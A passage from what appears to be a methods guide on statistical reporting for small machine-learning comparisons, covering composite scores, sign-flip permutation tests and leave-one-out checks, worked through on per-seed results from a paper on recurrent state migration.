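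The primary metric should depend on the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. It also needs a precise definition, because specifying only "pass@k" lets researchers pick the k at which their method wins.

Even a well-chosen test can give a result that is easy to misread. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi specified four comparisons in advance and applied Holm's correction. The one significant result was that debate beat voting by 7.3 points (corrected p = 0.007) when each agent saw only part of the evidence. However, debate got only 18.2% of these four-choice questions right, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. A debate in which agents received messages from unrelated questions scored 24.8%. Leaving out these secondary results would have made debate seem useful.

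### One composite score or several metrics

A composite score combines several metrics into one. Its main advantage is that it can help a team choose one method when the separate metrics disagree. It also needs only one test, and combining several noisy measures of the same ability can reduce the noise. In the invented example, the average of the accuracy and format effects is −0.025, with an interval from −0.52 to +0.47. That interval is a little narrower than the one for accuracy alone, but just as inconclusive about which method is better.

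The weights in a composite are hard to choose because the data don't show which are right. In the example of the model that declines to answer, A was seven points worse on accuracy over all questions and 14 points better on the share of its answers that were correct. A scores higher on the composite if the second metric gets more than a third of the weight, and B scores higher if it gets less.

Equal weights also favour some metrics over others. As with averages over tasks, averaging raw scores makes the result depend on the units, and averaging standardised scores gives more influence to a metric that happens to vary less.

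A better approach is to assign a value to each outcome. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, declining is worth 0 and a wrong answer is worth −c. Over the 200 questions, B scores 140 − 60c and A scores 126 − 24c, so A is better when c is above about 0.39. In medicine, c may be far higher, which would make A clearly preferable. In brainstorming, c may be close to zero, which would make B preferable. Because the paper reports this threshold, readers with different needs can use the same results.

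No weights are needed when one method is at least as good as another on every metric and better on at least one, because it is then better under any positive weights. Economists call this Pareto dominance. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses it instead of adding up tokens, money, time and other resources, which have no natural exchange rate. Across 474 comparisons with sampled or budget-matched opponents, the multi-agent system did not beat the single model's accuracy in 74%. The single model was confirmed to be at least as good on both accuracy and resource use in only 11%, largely because most of the studies did not record each system's resource use.

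A composite score near zero can combine a large gain on one metric with a large loss on another, so papers should report every metric separately, even if they also give a composite. A composite is most useful when the researchers fix the weights in advance, explain them in terms of a real decision, and show how far the weights could change before the other method scored higher.

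## A published comparison worked through: five models and three metrics

*Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (Qureshi, 2026) compares ways of updating the memory of small language models and reports one of its three metrics for each seed. Those per-seed values are enough to repeat most of the checks on real results.

The models read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. Each carries a state, a fixed list of numbers that summarises everything it has read. If developers change a model's parameters partway through a text, the state still reflects the old parameters. Rereading the whole text with the new parameters, known as full replay, gives the correct state, but this requires keeping the text. Qureshi studies what a model could store instead of the text, before anyone knows what the change will be.

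### Two ways to store a curve

Qureshi trained five models from different seeds on a small collection of news articles. Each state has 64 numbers, and the parameter changes affect only eight of them. Each of the eight depends on one adjustable setting, so its value can be plotted as a curve over every possible setting. Both methods approximate the curve with a cubic polynomial, and both need 256 bytes.

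The degree-three method stores the value at the original setting and three coefficients. If *a* is the change in the setting, the estimate is

value at the original setting + c₁a + c₂a² + c₃a³

The first term it leaves out is proportional to a⁴, so doubling a small change multiplies the error by about 16. Cubic interpolation instead tracks the values under four fixed settings spread over the permitted range. Once the new setting is known, it fits a cubic through those four points and evaluates it at that setting. This spreads the error more evenly over the range.

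State error measures how far the estimated numbers are from those full replay would give. Each model processed eight stretches of text, with eight parameter changes in each. For each model, Qureshi adds the squared errors over all 64 changes, divides by the sum of the squared correct values and takes the square root. A perfect method scores 0, and setting all eight numbers to zero scores 1. Keeping the old state unchanged scores about 0.03.

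### The five paired differences

The errors in the table are in hundred-thousandths, so 100 means 0.001. A negative difference means cubic interpolation had the lower error. The last column gives the average recalculated without that row's seed.

| Seed | Cubic interpolation | Degree three | Difference | Mean difference without this seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.78 | 70.09 | +23.69 | −33.3 |
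| 1 | 43.86 | 31.18 | +12.68 | −30.6 |
| 2 | 84.66 | 97.01 | −12.35 | −24.3 |
| 3 | 16.76 | 19.89 | −3.13 | −26.6 |
| 4 | 25.91 | 156.42 | −130.51 | +5.2 |
| Mean | 53.0 | 74.9 | −21.9 | |

Cubic interpolation has the lower error with three of the five seeds. The mean difference is −0.000219 and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.000623, so d_z is about −0.35 (d_av is −0.49). Qureshi reports a 95% interval of −0.00099 to +0.00055 for the mean difference and a t-test p-value of 0.475.

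Cubic interpolation's error is 25% lower on average, using the geometric mean of the ratios, with an interval from 75% lower to 120% higher. The interval for d_z runs from roughly −1.2 to +0.6. The data are therefore consistent with either a large advantage for cubic interpolation or a moderate one for the degree-three method.

The standard deviation is itself uncertain. With five seeds, the 95% interval for its true value runs from 0.60 to 2.9 times the observed value.

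### The sign-pattern test

Qureshi also reports a p-value of 0.75 from a test that does not assume a normal distribution. Holt and Sullivan (2023), in *Permutation tests for experimental data*, trace the test to Ronald Fisher. If the two methods were interchangeable, swapping their labels on any seed would give an equally likely result, so seed 0 could just as well have produced −23.69 as +23.69. Five seeds have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs. The test calculates the mean difference for each pattern and counts the means that are at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

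For Qureshi's data, 24 of the 32 patterns qualify, a proportion of 0.75. Seed 4's difference is larger in magnitude than the other four combined, so every pattern gives a mean between 15.7 and 36.5 hundred-thousandths from zero. The observed 21.9 is towards the low end of that range because the differences for seeds 0 and 1 have the opposite sign to seed 4's.

With five pairs, a two-sided sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.0625. There are 32 possible sign patterns, and the observed pattern and its mirror image, in which every sign is reversed, always count toward the p-value. The minimum is therefore 2/32, even if one method wins every time by a large margin. The sign test has the same limit.

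*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, calls this limit the test's resolution and distinguishes it from power. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, the three paired differences were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, all in the same direction. The two-sided p-value was 0.25, the lowest that three pairs allow.

More text per model would not lower the smallest possible two-sided p-value, because it adds no pairs. Qureshi has 320 parameter changes per method but combines the 64 from each model into one score, leaving five pairs. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) used seven seeds for its main comparison, which lowers that minimum to 2/128, or 0.016.

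With many pairs, a computer can sample the patterns instead of listing them all. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) lists every pattern for up to 20 tasks. For 36 tasks, which have about 69 billion patterns, it samples 100,000 at random.

Like the Wilcoxon test, the sign-pattern test assumes that gains and losses of the same size are equally likely if there is no effect. The pairs must also be independent. According to *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, the test is therefore invalid for cross-validation folds, which researchers create by repeatedly splitting one dataset into training and test parts.

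### What one seed does to the result

Leaving out any one of seeds 0 to 3 changes the size of the mean difference but not its sign. Leaving out seed 4 makes the mean slightly positive (+0.000052) and changes d_z from −0.35 to +0.32. The standard deviation falls from 0.000623 to 0.000161, and the 95% interval narrows to between −0.00020 and +0.00031. Seed 4 therefore accounts for the apparent advantage of cubic interpolation and most of the uncertainty about it.

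Holt and Sullivan show how strongly one pair can affect the sign-pattern test. In an experiment with six pairs, all six differences had the expected sign and the one-sided p-value was 1/64. When they replaced one price of 329 with a hypothetical 700, the p-value rose to 26/64. A rank test was less affected, giving a p-value of 14/64. They consider this sensitivity useful when the extreme value is real and harmful when it comes from an error. Ranking Qureshi's five differences by size gives rank sums of 8 for cubic interpolation and 7 for degree three, the most even split possible with five pairs.

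Removing one seed discards a fifth of the data, and the original mean was only 0.8 standard errors from zero, so a change of sign is not surprising. Results from much larger datasets can also depend on a few data points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, was enough to change the top-ranked model. The method also identifies those votes, so researchers can inspect them.

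A leave-one-out check is a reason to investigate seed 4, not to delete it, and the paper's other results suggest an explanation. Qureshi also tested a simpler interpolation method that stores values at the original setting and at both ends of the permitted range, so it should be most accurate there. The coefficient method of the same size had about five times the interpolation method's error with seed 4, but at most half its error with every other seed. We would expect this pattern if seed 4's new settings were close to an end of the range, where stored coefficients are least accurate.

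If so, the seed 4 result is not due to chance, and cubic interpolation would be better for large parameter changes but make little difference for smaller ones. Qureshi's supplement includes the settings, so researchers could check this explanation and then test it on new seeds with deliberately large and small changes.

### Three metrics, two directions

Qureshi reports two more metrics. Predictive divergence compares the model's probabilities for the next byte with those it would give after full replay, and is zero when they are identical. Loss, in bits per byte, measures how badly the model predicts the actual text, and Qureshi gives it relative to full replay. Lower is better for both. The table shows means and standard deviations over the five seeds.

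| Metric | Cubic interpolation | Degree three | Difference | Lower on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State error (hundred-thousandths) | 53.0 ± 34.6 | 74.9 ± 55.0 | −21.9 | Cubic interpolation |
| Predictive divergence (billionths of a nat) | 0.28 ± 0.23 | 1.10 ± 1.83 | −0.82 | Cubic interpolation |
| Loss relative to full replay (millionths of a bit per byte) | +0.48 ± 1.13 | −0.94 ± 2.28 | +1.42 | Degree three |

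Chance could easily produce this disagreement in sign, but the metrics also measure different things. Predictive divergence measures how closely a method's predictions match those of full replay, while loss measures how well the method predicts the text. An inaccurate state can occasionally predict the text better than an accurate one by luck.

When the five models kept their old state, their state error was about 40 times that of the degree-three method, yet all five predicted the text better than they did after full replay. The average improvement was tiny, at 48 millionths of a bit per byte. A t-test on the five differences gives a p-value of 0.04, while the sign-pattern test gives 0.0625, the lowest possible with five models. All five read the same stretches of text, so the improvement may not hold on other text.

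### What the published figures allow a reader to calculate

For state error, the seed-by-seed scores are enough to compute the interval, run both tests and do the leave-one-out check. For predictive divergence and loss, the paper reports only summaries for each method. The standard deviation of the paired differences cannot be calculated from those summaries because it also depends on how the two methods' scores correlate across seeds.

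A reader can still bound the confidence interval by trying the two most extreme correlations. For predictive divergence, the 95% interval for the difference is −2.8 to +1.2 billionths of a nat with a perfect positive correlation, and −3.4 to +1.7 with a perfect negative one. Both intervals contain zero, so the t-test would not be significant at any correlation.

For loss, Qureshi also prints the lowest and highest score over the five seeds. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) warns that a range over seeds is not a confidence interval, and that comparing a gap between models with that range tests for neither a difference nor equivalence. But the two extremes, together with the means and standard deviations, limit the correlation to between about −0.91 and +0.73. The interval for the difference then runs from −0.6 to +3.5 millionths of a bit per byte in the most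 favourable case, and from −2.7 to +5.6 in the least favourable.

Even in the least favourable case, an equivalence test would exclude any difference in loss above about 4.6 millionths of a bit per byte. Setting the eight affected numbers to zero raised the loss by about 10,000 millionths, over two thousand times as much. The choice between the two methods therefore makes almost no difference to these models' predictions on this text, although it remains unclear which reconstructs the state better. Qureshi explains that the models can also use the current byte directly, which makes their predictions less dependent on the state.

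Without paired scores, a reader cannot run the sign-pattern test on predictive divergence or loss, or see the effect of leaving out a seed. This matters most for the degree-three method's divergence, whose standard deviation is larger than its mean even though divergence cannot be negative. Four seeds at 0.28 and one at 4.4 would produce the printed figures. If the paper's data look like that and the outlier is seed 4, cubic interpolation's advantage on this metric would also disappear when that seed is left out. The supplement contains numerical results that might show whether this is the case.

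### A second task that points the other way

Qureshi also compared the methods on a synthetic task, with five newly fitted models that track an artificial system. This time the paper reports the prediction error for every seed, and the degree-three method has the lower error on four of the five. Its mean error is 0.0000215, about an eighth of cubic interpolation's 0.000173. One seed accounts for 95.7% of the degree-three method's total error, but the method is still ahead when that seed is left out.

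If positive values favour the degree-three method, d_z is +0.53 on the synthetic task and −0.35 for state error in the language models. Someone who averaged these two values would report "mean d 0.09, standard deviation 0.62, one of two tasks won", which is very close to the invented summary line.

The two tests' p-values differ more for the synthetic task than for the language models. The t-test gives 0.30 because one very large difference inflates the standard deviation. The sign-pattern test gives 4/32, or 0.125, because the largest differences all have the same sign. Neither p-value is strong evidence of a difference between the methods, but the results are no reason to think the methods perform alike on each task.

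### How to state the result

An accurate statement of the language-model comparison could be this short:

With five trained models, cubic interpolation had a lower state error than degree-three coefficients on three seeds and a higher one on two. The mean difference was −0.00022 (95% interval −0.00099 to +0.00055; sign-pattern p = 0.75), and its direction depends on one seed. These results do not show which method has the lower state error, and because no equivalence margin was fixed in advance, they do not show that the methods are equivalent either. Mean predictive divergence was also lower with cubic interpolation, while loss was lower with degree three by 1.4 millionths of a bit per byte.

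Any report of a small paired comparison should publish the following:

- Each method's score for every task and seed, on every metric. With these, readers can calculate almost everything else. Singh prints the differences between compression methods seed by seed, so that anyone can check by their signs whether the winner changed.
- The formula for d and its standardiser, including whether the standard deviation is across items, seeds or tasks. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) also specifies that its standard deviations divide by the number of seeds and not by one less. With five seeds, that makes them about 11% smaller.
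- An interval for each mean difference, with the number of independent units behind it. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering studies, requires intervals for all primary metrics, along with the number of runs and the exact model version. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) gives one interval for new test items and another for new training seeds.
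- The smallest effect of interest, in the metric's own units, and when the researchers chose it.
- All the metrics the researchers measured, which direction is better on each, and which one they named as primary before seeing the results.
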